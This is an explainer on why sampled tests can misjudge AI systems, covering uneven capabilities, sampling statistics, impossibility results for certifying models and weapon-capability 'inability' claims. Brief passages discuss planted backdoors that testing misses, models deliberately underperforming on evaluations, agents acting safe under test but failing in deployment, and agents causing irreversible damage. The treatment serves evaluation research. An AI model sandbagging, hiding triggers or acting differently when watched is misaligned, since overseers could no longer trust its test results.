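# Detecting capability jumps and failures in AI systems through sampling

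## Why a sample of tests can mislead about an AI system

AI testers give a system a set of tasks, score the results, and infer how the system will do on tasks that nobody tried. They have to infer this because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, accept anything a person can type, and no one can test all of it. Like pollsters, testers take a sample and treat the results as representative of the whole. Developers, buyers and regulators then use those results to decide whether a model is good enough to use or safe enough to release.

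A *test item* is one prompt or task that a tester gives to a model and scores. The items represent a *task family*, the set of tasks that a claim about the model covers, such as "reviewing commercial leases" or "solving grade-school arithmetic problems". Testers often take their items from a benchmark, a ready-made collection meant to measure one ability. Users request some tasks in a family more often than others. A model's *deployment distribution* is the mix of tasks it is given in real use and how often each occurs. Its *failure rate* is the share of uses, drawn from a stated distribution, in which it fails.

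A failure rate means little without a stated mix of tasks, because the same model can fail at different rates on different mixes. Suppose a model misreads 1% of standard leases and 30% of leases with handwritten amendments. A law firm with amendments in one lease out of ten will see a failure rate of 3.9%, while a firm with amendments in half its leases will see 15.5%. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents a theory in which a benchmark scores one mix of tasks while each organisation has its own. In this theory, losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

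A random sample of the tasks a model will face in deployment gives an unbiased estimate of its average failure rate, even if the model is erratic. But testers seldom have such a sample. They use the tasks they have and assume, usually without saying so, that success on one task is evidence of success on similar or easier ones.

### Why the assumption works for people

For people, a sample of tests is usually a good guide to related skills. A student who passes a calculus exam can add fractions, so examiners don't check. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that in people "one kind of skill can often predict abilities at similar skills", and that this fails for AI. Exams also rely on unstated assumptions about who is taking them. A bar exam can be short partly because no human candidate has memorised large portions of the internet.

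People doubted that human ideas of difficulty apply to machines before language models existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers fairly easily, but that the perception and movement of a one-year-old remained difficult or impossible for them. He argued that natural selection has refined sight and movement over an immense span of time, so people find them effortless, whereas abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels hard. On this account, how hard a task feels depends on human evolution and is a poor guide to how much computation the task needs. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that Moravec's paradox, as the observation is now called, describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on and does not predict what will be hard for AI. If Narayanan is right, testers cannot make that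 prediction by reversing the human ranking of difficulty either.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) examined the problem in office work and introduced the word "jagged" that most later writers use. It reports a randomised experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. After each consultant did a practice task without AI, the researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (the strongest model available at the time), or with GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting. One group of 385 consultants worked through 18 tasks involved in inventing and launching a shoe. The other 373 used a spreadsheet and a set of interview notes to advise a fictional chief executive on which brand had the most room to grow. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews showed that the answer it suggested was wrong.

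On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Graders also scored their answers about 32% higher, according to the journal version by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026). The working paper, which had two graders per answer instead of three, put the gain above 40%. On the brand case, GPT-4 made consultants less accurate. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and the instruction. Graders who did not know the right answer still rated the AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong.

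The brand case cannot show how common such tasks are, because the researchers revised it until GPT-4 got it wrong. They also measured people working with a model, not the model alone. Still, both sets of tasks came from the same job, and an executive at the firm described them as close to the consultants' daily work. A tester who had sampled only the shoe tasks would have had no reason to expect trouble with the brand case. By contrast, the consultants' results on one case had a weak but real connection to their results on another. Those who got the practice case right were about 11 percentage points more likely to get the main one right.

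GPT-4 is long obsolete, and the kinds of errors AI systems make have changed since. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who co-authored the experiment, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking it to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. From a single prompt, the model worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games. Asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments, and produced a plan that would have impressed him if it had come from a team of MBA students.

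Mollick then asked for a fun reconstruction of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model covered all 35 major works on the syllabus, and Mollick and other AI systems checked the result and found no major errors. Yet Mollick called the first version "accurate and joyless", and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model also explained the poems' rhythm confidently without taking account of what Auden had written about them. Each repair took minutes once Mollick complained, but the model had flagged none of the faults itself.

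This is one user's account of single attempts, and Mollick wonders whether vague instructions were partly to blame. The case is still awkward for testers, because the joyless course would have earned full marks under a scoring key that checked only facts.

### Two opposite errors, and a third that comes with time

*Uneven performance*, or jaggedness, means that an AI system gets expert results on some tasks but fails at others that people find similar or easier. Jaggedness is therefore defined relative to human performance. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats a model as smooth if it is equally far above or below people at everything. The paper also proposes an index of jaggedness.

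A model's uneven ability can mislead a tester in either direction. A *weak spot* is a small group of related tasks on which a generally strong model often fails. If the test items come mostly from areas where the model is strong, the tester reports a low failure rate, and users discover the weak spot later. Random sampling can also miss it. If a weak spot makes up one task in a thousand, a random sample of 200 tasks will include none from it about four times in five. Users may not expect these failures. Morris and colleagues warn that people who see a model excel in one area tend to overestimate it elsewhere and trust it too much.

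A *capability spike* is an ability far above the model's general level. A broad sample of tests may miss it, leading a tester who has sampled only areas where the model is mediocre to conclude that the model is harmless. Morris and colleagues call the general level the model's floor, and argue that spikes will surprise people who track only the floor. For example, a model could suddenly become good at finding software vulnerabilities, which could put power grids or banks at risk before anyone had improved the defences. They also argue that not every spike should be treated as a catastrophe, because a complex attack rarely depends on one narrow skill and requires reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together. They therefore recommend that testers track the floor as well as spikes, since a higher floor makes dangerous spikes more likely and gives a model more abilities to combine with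 them.

The remedies have to share the same budget. Test items that resemble ordinary work help find the weak spots that users will run into, but they reveal almost nothing about rare dangerous abilities. Items aimed at those abilities don't measure everyday reliability.

Test results can also go out of date. A well-drawn sample describes only the model that took the test, and developers replace their models every few months. Morris and colleagues give scores for ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles on which people average 64.2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75%. A report that Google's leading model was worse than the average person at these puzzles would have been correct about the first model and wrong about the second, even if the tester had made no mistake. A *capability jump* is a rise in ability between two tests that is much larger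 than the earlier trend predicts. We can't tell from the Gemini scores alone whether this rise was a jump or ordinary progress, because two scores are too few to establish the earlier trend.

### Where the unevenness comes from

The causes are hard to isolate in a large commercial model. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, built a model small enough to show one of them. The task is the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until the tiles are in order. Bhatia wrote the game as a language of 17 symbols, with one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop for "solved". A sentence in this language gives the starting board in 16 symbols and then lists the tiles to slide, in order. Bhatia generated a million random starting boards, solved each with a conventional algorithm,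 and trained a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, to predict the next symbol in the resulting sentences.

Bhatia then tested the model on 3,000 random boards that were not in its training data. On 2,996 of them, it played exactly the algorithm's moves. It solved two more by a different route and failed on the other two. Despite this record, it failed on a board one move from completion. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move, which lost the game. It did the same with a board that was already solved, where the right response was a full stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability above 97%, so a tester could not have used its confidence to detect the failures.

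The explanation is that random boards are almost never close to solved. The puzzle has about 10.5 trillion arrangements, and most need at least 30 moves. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none. Every training solution passed through nearly solved positions, but the solutions were written as lists of moves, so those positions were never written out as starting boards. The test was also unlikely to include such boards, since a sample of 3,000 random boards has roughly one chance in a thousand of containing even one.

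Bhatia's estimate of 99.9% was therefore correct for random boards, but it would badly mislead anyone whose users wanted help finishing a nearly solved puzzle. A human learner would have mastered nearly solved boards first. The toy model had only one narrow source of data. Developers train commercial models on vast and varied text, which leaves fewer gaps in their abilities and makes the remaining gaps harder to predict.

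More data can reduce a model's errors everywhere without making them more even. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) represents a model's knowledge as scattered points along a line of tasks. The model is right at the points and interpolates between them, so its expected error is greatest in the middle of the widest gaps. Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across covers 80% of the distance on long spans, and so experiences an average of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the long ones.

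This picture assumes that users choose tasks without knowing where the system is reliable. Gans shows that users who do know this do much better, though learning it may be slow. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but allow that a sufficiently advanced system might one day train itself to overcome its deficits.

Some gaps also close much faster than others, depending on whether a computer can mark the answers. Developers improve models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, which is easier when checking is automatic. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, credits this for the rapid gains in programming, where code follows exact rules, and in mathematics, where models can write proofs in Lean, a language that a computer verifies. Lee draws a comparison with robots, which can learn to walk in simulation because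 the floor doesn't move, but go wrong when hammering a nail if the simulated grip and friction are even slightly off. Lee sees work that involves other people as more like hammering. The tasks that are easiest to train on are also the cheapest to score, so a tester short of money will tend to sample the areas where the model is strongest.

A sample of tests can also miss failures caused by learned shortcuts. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review describes a neural network from 2018 that classified images of skin lesions with high accuracy. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers appeared often in the training images of malignant lesions but not in those of benign ones. This shortcut would improve its score on test images from the same clinics, and only images in which rulers were not associated with malignancy would reveal the problem.

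In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) propose that models lack a training signal for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, such as metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking) and cognitive flexibility. They also present evidence that current benchmarks leave these functions largely unmeasured. If they are right, tests are least likely to cover the abilities that training has also neglected. Fable 5.2's silence about the faults in its Auden course would fit this account, but one anecdote is far from enough to confirm it.

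## Deciding what claim the tests must support

Whether a gap in a test matters depends on what the tester wants to conclude. Bhatia's result of 99.9% on random boards supported a claim about other random boards, but not the claim that the model could play the 15 puzzle. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what the researchers actually measured and what claims that supports, two questions taken from the journal clubs where graduate students critique scientific papers.

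AI testers usually want to make one of three kinds of claim. "The model misreads at most 6% of this firm's leases" is a claim about an average failure rate in a stated use. "The model can add" is a claim about a whole family of tasks, so one wrong sum refutes it. "The model cannot help a novice make a weapon" denies that the model has an ability above some level, so one success refutes it. A thousand test scores can settle the claim about leases but provide almost no evidence about the other two.

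### Items, tasks, capabilities and protocols

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (2026), a paper by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski for the machine-learning conference ICML, works out when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a whole task family. They define a *task* as a rule for drawing test items plus a judge that scores the answers. For example, reviewing one firm's leases is a single task with thousands of possible items. In arithmetic, they treat every sum as its own task, so 17 + 25 is a task with one item.

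A *capability* is any quantity that depends only on how the model performs across all the tasks in the family, such as its failure rate on each task or on the worst one. An *evaluation protocol* is a procedure for choosing a finite number of items, possibly based on earlier answers, and estimating the capability from the scores. The protocol succeeds if, for every model under consideration, the estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ.

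Under these definitions, a capability belongs to a model and a task family together, so a tester who redefines the family changes the claim, even if the sample contains the same 500 items. The guarantee must also hold for *every* model under consideration, so a protocol that works on most models but gives a wrong answer for one does not meet this requirement.

### Averages, in one setting or many

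A claim about the average failure rate in one setting is the easiest to support, because it needs only a random sample of items from that setting. The number of tests required grows as 1/ε², where ε is the margin of error, so halving the margin takes four times as many tests.

The number of tests needed multiplies when the claim covers several *environments*, which is Wu and colleagues' word for settings with different mixes of items. They prove that m unrelated environments can require on the order of m/ε² tests. In their proof, each environment consists of a single question, and the model gets that question wrong with a probability of either ½ + 2ε or ½ − 2ε, chosen at random for each environment. To estimate the failure rate within ε, the tester has to determine which probability applies. This takes on the order of 1/ε² tests, just as it takes on the order of 1/ε² flips to tell a coin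 slightly biased towards heads from one slightly biased towards tails. Results from one environment give no information about the others, so the tester has to repeat this in all m environments. For 50 environments and a margin of five percentage points, m/ε² is 20,000, before a constant factor. Asking only about the worst environment doesn't help, because the tester doesn't know which one that is.

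Real environments usually overlap. If amended leases are much alike at the two law firms, which have amendments in 10% and 50% of their leases, a tester can reweight a single sample to serve both. If 30% of the sampled leases have amendments, each amended lease counts as a third of a lease (0.1/0.3) for the first firm, and each standard lease counts as 1.29 leases (0.9/0.7). For the second firm, the weights are 1.67 and 0.71. With the same failure rates as before, 1% on standard leases and 30% on amended ones, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 7 failures on standard leases and 90 on amended ones. Weighting these failures gives overall rates of 3.9% and 15.5%, which are correct for the two firms.

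Reweighting has a price, because a few heavily weighted items can swing the estimate. Wu and colleagues measure that price with the *χ²-radius* (chi-squared radius). For an environment p and a sampling mix q, first calculate

χ²(p‖q) = Σ p(z)²/q(z) − 1,

where the sum runs over all items z, and p(z) and q(z) are the shares of item z in the environment and in the sample. The result is 0 when the two mixes are identical, and it grows when the environment is rich in items that the sample seldom includes. The radius of a family of environments p₁, …, pₘ is then

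V = min over q of [max over i of χ²(pᵢ‖q)].

The sampling mix to use is the one with the smallest worst-case mismatch across the environments. On the order of (1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε² tests are then enough to estimate the failure rate in all m environments at once.

For the two law firms, the best mix is the one above, with 30% amended leases, and V is 0.19. V would still be 0.19 with a hundred firms, as long as each had amendments in 10% to 50% of its leases, and the bound on the number of tests would rise only with the logarithm of the number of firms. If the hundred firms had no kind of lease in common, V would be 99, and the factor 1 + V would raise the bound to the number of tests needed to test each firm separately.

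Wu and colleagues also prove that a tester who draws every item from one fixed mix needs a number of items at least proportional to (1 + V)/ε². The proof assumes that items extremely rare in the mix are not vastly more common in any environment, and they leave open whether the bound holds without this assumption. The assumption excludes a case in which V overstates the difficulty. Suppose 0.1% of an environment consists of items that the mix almost never produces. V can then be enormous, even though those items can change the environment's average by at most 0.1 percentage points.

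All of this assumes that the tester knows what each environment contains. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a self-driving car that is rarely tested in snow but whose owner drives in snow on nearly every trip. Suppose snow falls on one test drive in 10,000, and the tester records 1,000 drives. There is a roughly 90% chance that none of the drives includes snow, in which case the tester cannot distinguish a car that is safe in snow from one that always crashes in it. By Srivastava's bound, no method of estimating the owner's risk from those drives can guarantee an average error below about 23 percentage points.

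In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), language models wrote the rules of board games as programs, and a planner used each program to choose its moves. A program passed inspection if it predicted every move correctly in a sample of random games. Aguilar Martín added to one game a tiebreak rule that decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent planners. A program without this rule passed whenever the tiebreak did not come up in the sample. In 4,800 games, the planner using that program won 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for a planner using the correct rules. Passing the inspection was evidence that the program was accurate in random games, but not that a planner could play well with it.

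Aguilar Martín built another game to be as awkward as possible. In that game, a faulty program passed all 8,156 checks but lost every match. Replacing just one of the inspection's 2,000 random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault.

### Claims that allow no exceptions

If we claim that a system follows a rule, such as doing arithmetic or obeying a formal specification, a failure anywhere in the family counts against the claim. A pocket calculator that adds correctly 99.9999% of the time, for example, would not be acceptable. Wu and colleagues prove that testing alone cannot establish such claims in general, and their proof is short enough to work through with concrete numbers.

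Suppose a model's inputs are strings of 30 binary digits. There are 2³⁰ possible inputs, about 1.07 billion, which is roughly the number of three-word sequences that a 1,000-word vocabulary allows. The model's answer to each input is either right or wrong. The tester may choose each input after seeing the earlier answers, and at the end must state how many of all the possible inputs the model gets wrong, to within 500.

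Suppose a secret coin toss decides which model the tester gets. If it lands heads, the model is perfect; if tails, it fails on a block of 1,001 consecutive inputs, starting at a random place, and answers correctly everywhere else. As long as every answer is correct, the tester asks either model the same questions, so even a plan that adapts to the answers amounts to a fixed list.

Each question on the list has a chance of about 1,001 in 1.07 billion of landing in the block, so a list of 268,167 questions has at most a one in four chance of including any question from the block. The tester with the flawed model therefore sees only correct answers at least three times in four.

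The tester must still name a number. An answer of 500 or less is off by more than 500 if the model is flawed, since the true count is then 1,001, and an answer above 500 is off by more than 500 if the model is perfect. Every answer is therefore wrong in one of the two cases, so the chance of a wrong answer is at least ¾ × ½, or three in eight. This is higher than the one in three that Wu and colleagues allow. Choosing the questions at random doesn't help, because a random plan amounts to picking a fixed list by chance, and every fixed list has the same problem.

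The flawed model can be simple, because it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers, which a small circuit can do. A tester can ask far more questions than there are symbols in a full description of that circuit and still miss the fault. Each extra bit in the input also doubles the number of questions a tester can ask without finding a faulty block of the same size.

The same block barely changes the average because it makes up less than one input in a million. A user whose inputs are spread evenly would meet a failure about once in 1.07 million uses. After 268,167 correct answers to randomly chosen questions, a tester could say with great confidence that the model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, and this would be true of both models. But the tester would have learned very little about whether the model is perfect, since the probability of a flaw was 50% before testing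 and is still at least 43% afterward.

### How far the proof applies to real models

The proof assumes that the tester sees only inputs and outputs, and that failures may be anywhere. An opponent could then scatter 1,001 failures among whatever inputs the tester skipped, so the tester would have to try all but 1,000 of the inputs to be certain of finding one. If the tester knew that failures always came in unbroken runs of 1,001, checking every 1,001st input would be sure to find every run, and would take about 1.07 million tests instead of 1.07 billion.

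Wu and colleagues themselves give a more dramatic exception. A *parity function* computes whether the number of 1s among certain chosen digits of the input is odd or even. Suppose the correct function uses all 30 digits and the model ignores the last one. The model is then wrong whenever the last digit is 1, which is half the time. Any two different parity functions likewise disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If a tester knows that the model computes some parity function, 20 random questions will fail to expose a wrong one only about one time in a million. So few questions are enough, even though the number of possible inputs is the same as before, because a model of this type cannot be wrong on just a few inputs.

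It is unclear whether language models are more like parity functions or the circuit with a hidden block. Wu and colleagues expect their impossibility result to extend to neural networks, but they have not proved it. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to put failures in a random interval. But an attacker who plants a backdoor, a secret trigger that switches on bad behaviour, is deliberately building a version of the hidden block, so the worst-case assumption is realistic in that case.

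Accidental failures seem to follow more of a pattern. A tester who knew how Bhatia had generated the training boards could have predicted where the puzzle model would fail. Aguilar Martín also found that in small games with fully specified rules, every program that passed the random inspection was also correct in competent play. No compact but wrong set of rules fitted all the sampled games, which is a small-scale example of the parity exception.

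Evidence from larger models is mixed. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports how often AI agents did irreversible damage on a set of 20 tasks. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did damage on seven tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 did damage on one. The failures were concentrated in some tasks, which helps a tester who can guess which ones. But they were also intermittent, and a single audit of Opus 4.6 on its one damaging task would miss the problem 84% of the time. One safe run therefore doesn't rule out later failures on the same task, whereas one correct answer in the hidden-block proof rules out failure on that input. The study also can't show whether these models have small hidden blocks elsewhere, because 20 tasks can reveal only failures common enough to appear among them.

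Testers who cannot rely on a pattern in the failures can drop the other assumption and look inside the model. Srivastava shows that if they use a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal state, the number of samples they need to estimate risk no longer depends on how rare the dangerous inputs were in testing. This requires a probe that works and inputs that reflect real use.

The claim can instead be about the software around the model. *Conflux* (2026) describes a checker called SLED that never runs the language model. It takes a written description of a system's defences, including who may use which tools and data, and assumes that the model might propose any action. It then explores everything that could happen up to a stated limit. This can rule out a violation completely, provided that the description matches the real system.

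Liu, in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, calls what all these methods supply a *bridge assumption*, meaning one that links test results to deployment. An unsafe agent can behave exactly like a safe one in every situation the tester can create and fail only in deployment. Test results therefore support claims about deployment only with a bridge assumption, such as a restriction on how the agent can behave or trusted evidence from outside its behaviour.

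### Claiming that an ability is absent

To show that a model lacks an ability, a tester has to collect failures, but a failure could mean either that the model can't do the task or that the tester didn't bring the ability out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Under that definition, a model may fail a test despite having the ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do. By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) had described this as a commonplace of the field.

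*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two hypotheses: that some method of prompting would get a harmful output from the model, and that no method would. If such outputs are rare, finding none is almost equally likely under both hypotheses, however many prompts are tried, so it hardly changes the odds. A single reproduced harmful output changes them a great deal, multiplying the odds that the model has the ability by 100 if the procedure gives a false alarm 1% of the time.

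A tester can still support the narrower claim that a model's success rate is below a chosen threshold, rather than that the model cannot do the task. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi check whether an evaluation has enough trials to support this narrower claim. When they applied this check to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited results showing that a model lacked a dangerous ability rested on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

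Testers must then connect a low success rate on test tasks to harm in the world. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, sets out the steps for cyberattacks. Testers first divide the risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. They pick the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model that fails at those will almost certainly fail at harder ones. They then choose practice exercises as stand-ins for the real attacks, and explain why the tests were thorough enough, including why they believe the model was not deliberately underperforming.

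Starting with the easiest scenarios is the weak step in the template because performance is uneven. Bhatia's model would have failed an inspection that began with easy boards, then solved almost every hard board. The template is safer if testers rank scenarios by how difficult they have been for similar models, or include some hard scenarios anyway. The institute says that confidence in such an argument should fall as results approach the threshold.

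The threshold must also be defined so that a result could cross it. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Part of the evidence came from exercises in which experts worked with the model, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's finding that 13 of the 16 participants in that exercise said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

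Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden improvement in advance. His question is fair because, without a number fixed beforehand, readers can see that the model improved and that Anthropic was not alarmed, but they can't check whether the results support the claim.

### Writing a claim that a sample can support

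Kaur points out that a measured harm rate depends on the model, the way testers prompt it, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and the way they draw the sample. Changing any of the last four changes the number without changing the model. A claim about a rate therefore has to include them. For the first law firm, it might read:

> Testers drew 1,000 leases at random from those that firm A received in 2026. One in ten had handwritten amendments. Version 3 of model X summarized each lease once, using the prompt in the appendix, and misread 39 of the 1,000. A summary counted as a misreading if two lawyers agreed that it got any clause wrong. With 95% confidence, the model misreads at most 6% of such leases. This assumes that firm A's mix of leases and the model's version and settings stay the same.

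Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, puts each question to a system several times and estimates how often its most frequent answer is acceptable, with a separate figure for each pair of system and benchmark. GPT-4.1 reached 96.8% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano reached 66.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Each figure has a lower bound at 95% confidence, between 1.5 and 8.5 points below it. A different system or set of questions requires a new measurement.

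If a client insists on a claim that a model "never" fails, the tester has to narrow the claim to a set of inputs small enough to test completely, or make the claim about another part of the system. For example, there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so a tester can check that a model adds every pair correctly. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, this claim needs no statistics. If its answers vary from run to run, the tester has to estimate an error rate. No sample can show that a model that pays invoices will never try to pay one twice, but an engineer may be able to prove that the payment software rejects any repeat payment of an invoice, whatever request the model sends.

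A claim that a model lacks an ability should name the people, tools, time and score, such as "in 16 hours with this model, no team of experts produced a plan that graders rated above 3 out of 10". This is much weaker than "the model cannot help design a weapon", which a later team with better tools could disprove without contradicting the weaker claim.

Testers are most likely to leave out the last sentence of the lease claim, which gives its assumptions, but readers need that sentence most. Wu and colleagues recommend that any guarantee state its assumptions about the task family. For example, if a new client brings firm A's share of amended leases to one half, the 6% limit no longer applies.

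## Choosing how many tests to run

The claim about firm A's leases relied on a sample of 1,000. That may be too many or too few, depending on how rare a failure the test has to detect.

### When the tests find nothing

Suppose a model fails on a share p of uses, and a tester draws n items independently from the same mix of tasks. The model passes any one item with probability 1 − p, so it passes all of them with probability

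(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each test independently has a small probability p of showing a failure, the chance that n tests show none is close to e^(−np), where np is the expected number of failures. That chance is still 37% when the expected number is one, and it falls to 5% when the expected number is three.

A set of 1,000 random tests has a 37% chance of missing a weak spot that covers one task in 1,000, even if the model fails every task in it. If the model fails only half of those tasks, the chance of seeing no failures rises to 61%. A single failure may not help much either, because it looks like an isolated mistake. The tester needs about 6,300 tests to have a 95% chance of drawing at least three tasks from the weak spot.

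Aguilar Martín calculates the expected loss from a fault by multiplying the chance of missing it by the harm it does. In his board game, the fault involved a tiebreak rule that decided 2.5% of random games, and it lowered the planner's win rate by 9.1 percentage points. An inspection of 20 random games misses the rule 60% of the time, so the expected loss is 5.5 points. With 100 games, it falls to 0.7 points. Aguilar Martín could calculate this because he had planted the fault himself, but a tester looking for unknown faults has to guess both the chance of a miss and the harm.

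A tester with n clean results can also ask which failure rates are still plausible. The usual convention is to reject any rate that would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the bound is

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system has no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

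| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses | Chance of drawing nothing from a weak spot of one task in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | almost 0 |

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can say that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. A service used a million times a day could still fail 1,000 times a day within that limit.

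The 95% confidence level describes the testing method, and a model that fails on exactly 0.1% of uses would still pass 3,000 tests without a failure about one time in twenty. Retesting raises that chance. If a tester draws a fresh batch of 3,000 items after each failed batch and reports only the clean one, that model will pass within ten batches about 40% of the time.

The rule of three can also lead testers to plan for no failures. Suppose the standard is at most one failure in 1,000 uses, and the model fails on average once in 2,000. It still has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests, which would put the upper bound above the standard. The 95% upper bound is 4.7/n after one failure in n tests and 6.3/n after two. To give this model an 80% chance of passing, testers have to plan about 19,500 tests and allow up to 12 failures. They should fix both numbers before starting.

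### When the tests find some failures

Once failures appear, the tester can report a range of plausible rates. Most introductory courses teach the normal approximation,

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the observed failure rate. It works well when the sample contains plenty of failures and plenty of passes. For the 39 misread leases out of 1,000, it gives 2.7% to 5.1%.

With one failure in 100 tests, the same formula gives −1% to 3%, although a failure rate can't be negative. With no failures, it gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 100 tests can prove a model never fails. A reporting checklist reproduced in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) warns researchers about the negative rates, but the false certainty is worse. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, then 100 tests will show no failures 37% of the time, and the interval will miss the true rate each time. The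 "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate only 63% of the time in this case. The formula uses a normal approximation, which is justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, a position paper by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), advises against this for small samples. The approximation can also be inaccurate in much larger samples when failures are rare, because it depends on the number of failures as well as the number of tests.

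The formula breaks down because it uses the observed rate to calculate its own margin of error. The *Wilson interval* instead tries every possible true rate p, calculates the margin that p would produce, and keeps p if the observed rate falls within it. Solving for the endpoints gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. One failure in 100 gives 0.2% to 5.4%, and the leases give 2.9% to 5.3%, which is inside the 6% limit in the claim.

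The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact probabilities. Its upper end is the failure rate at which the tester would see the observed number of failures or fewer 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which the tester would see that number or more 2.5% of the time. For one failure in 100 tests, the interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. A Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, so it is usually wider than necessary. Wilson intervals come close to 95% on average but can fall short at particular rates. Clopper–Pearson is better for setting a safety limit, and Wilson is better for describing the uncertainty without overstating it.

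Both methods put 2.5% in each tail, whereas the rule of three puts all 5% in one. With no failures in n tests, the upper end of a Clopper–Pearson interval is therefore about 3.7/n, compared with 3/n under the rule of three. Because the limit depends on the method, a report should state which one was used.

A model that passes 70 out of 70 tests could still have a failure rate of one in twenty. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) asked 12 models to solve engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks, some of which were impossible because the load or speed exceeded what the part could survive. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 70 of the impossible designs in two of the test sets, and GPT-6 Astra rejected 69. The Wilson intervals for the share missed are 0% to 5.2% for Opus 5.5 and 0.3% to 7.7% for GPT-6 Astra,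 so the difference is too small to rank the two models.

### Why 1,000 items can be worth 400

Every formula so far assumes that items are independent, but benchmark writers often produce several questions about one document or several versions of one problem. A model that misunderstands the document is likely to get all of its questions wrong, so the fourth question adds less information than the first.

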